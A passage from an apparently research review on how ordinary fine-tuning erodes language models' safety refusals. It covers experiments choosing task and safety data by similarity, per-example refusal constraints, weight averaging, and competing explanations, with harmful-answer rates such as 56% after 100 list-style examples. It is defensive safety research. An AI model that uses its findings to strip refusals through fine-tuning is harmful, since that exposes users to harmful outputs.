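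Any loss of skill was small or uncertain. The safety-trained model's quality score after Alpaca training was 5.96 out of 10 with nothing added, 5.66 with safety examples and 5.26 with the trigger. Elsewhere in the study, the same additions sometimes raised the score, so these differences could be noise. Summary quality hardly changed. The study didn't measure over-refusal separately. The paper calls the harmful answers jailbreaks, but they resulted from fine-tuning, and the test requests were plain.

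### Choosing data that differs from the safety data

Hsiung and colleagues also propose a cause: refusals are fragile when the new task resembles the data that taught them. To test this, they gave Llama-2-7B different subsets of the safety examples, chosen by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the later task. They then fine-tuned on the task with no protection:

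| New task | Safety examples used | Similar to task | Random | Unlike task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.33% | 56.33% | 45.33% |
| Summaries | 5,000 | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 55.00% | 48.67% | 47.67% |

Of the subsets, the dissimilar one always produced the fewest harmful answers, but most of the differences are small. Judging by the rates, the test had 300 prompts, so chance could easily produce a 5-point gap. The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points comes from the larger Llama-2-13B. Using more safety data had a bigger effect. With the full safety set, the rates were 32.33% for Alpaca and 29.67% for summaries, lower than with any subset.

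Similarity may not be the cause either. The dissimilar examples also had more widely spread similarity scores, so they may have been more varied, and safety training on varied examples could last longer whatever the later task is. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare subsets that are equally varied but differ in their similarity to the task.

The experiment also varies the safety data, which a developer working with someone else's finished model can't change. That developer can only choose different task data, and earlier evidence on doing so conflicts with the experiment's result. When Li and colleagues reformatted answers in a style closer to the model's own, fine-tuning did less damage. Task data that resembles a model's usual answers may have a different effect from task data that resembles its safety examples.

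In a preliminary experiment more relevant to narrow instruction-following, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples from a group that was mostly requests for lists. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.33%, which they attribute to overfitting on very similar examples. Data that teaches a single output format could have the same effect, even if every example is harmless.

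Other selection methods rate each example's effect on the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores each example by how far it pushes the weights in a "danger direction" compared with a safe one. The paper acknowledges that the score depends on how sensitive the starting model is to those directions. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, object that rating examples one at a time ignores the dataset as a whole. The list experiment supports this objection, because 100 requests that each looked ordinary did serious damage together.

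### Constraints on single examples

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit while some jailbreaks still succeed. For example, if 95 prompts have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, and the policy is within the limit despite failing badly on five prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises the same objection to adding an averaged safety loss during fine-tuning, and proposes limiting how often safety gets worse.

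Hounie and colleagues instead set a limit for every training example. The probability of a refusal must stay above a minimum on each harmful prompt and below a maximum on each harmless one. Within those limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each example has its own multiplier, which grows while the model violates that example's limit, so hard prompts get more weight than easy ones. An optional relaxation lets the model violate a limit, with a penalty, when meeting it would move the model too far from the reference model.

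This reduced the worst failures. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for a limit on the average. The model refused 100% of held-out harmful prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 5%. With average limits or the other methods, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. A separate cost model rated 96% of the trained model's answers on another benchmark as harmless, so the result doesn't depend only on matching refusal phrases.

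The experiment supports the idea that averaging leaves some prompts unprotected. But the starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on long Alpaca answers, and the method had to add refusals rather than preserve them. Ordinary AlpacaEval instructions also rarely provoke needless refusals, so the 5% loss may understate over-refusal. Limits on training prompts don't guarantee protection against new jailbreaks, and the main experiments didn't test any.

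### Averaging the weights

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) challenges the assumption that harmless data inevitably damages refusal, and argues that the way developers optimise the model deserves more attention. The proposed remedy is an exponential moving average of the weights. In its standard form, the average after step $t$ is

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1 - \eta)\,\theta_t,$$

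where $\theta_t$ are the newly trained weights, $\bar{\theta}_0$ are the original ones and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. The average changes slowly and keeps part of the original model. With $\eta = 0.99$, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. A longer run would need a higher $\eta$, which also slows learning.

The paper claims lower safety risk at comparable task performance in experiments on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. If so, the damage to safety isn't a necessary result of learning the task. As in the comparison of verifiable rewards with supervised training, part of the benefit could come from the model learning less, so ordinary fine-tuning stopped early would be a useful control.

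*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes a competing explanation, that updates which improve a task conflict with those that preserve safety. If so, better optimisation can reduce the damage but not remove its cause. The evidence for an inherent conflict is mixed, because the similarity between the two kinds of update oscillated around zero during training and often fell below it. A persistent conflict should keep the similarity clearly negative, and values around zero suggest that many updates barely affect safety.

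Small harmful shifts could still add up. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* links the loss of safety to accumulated weight drift, which averaging would slow. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. That would help explain why a trigger phrase can restore refusals, and it means that a high rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to refuse.
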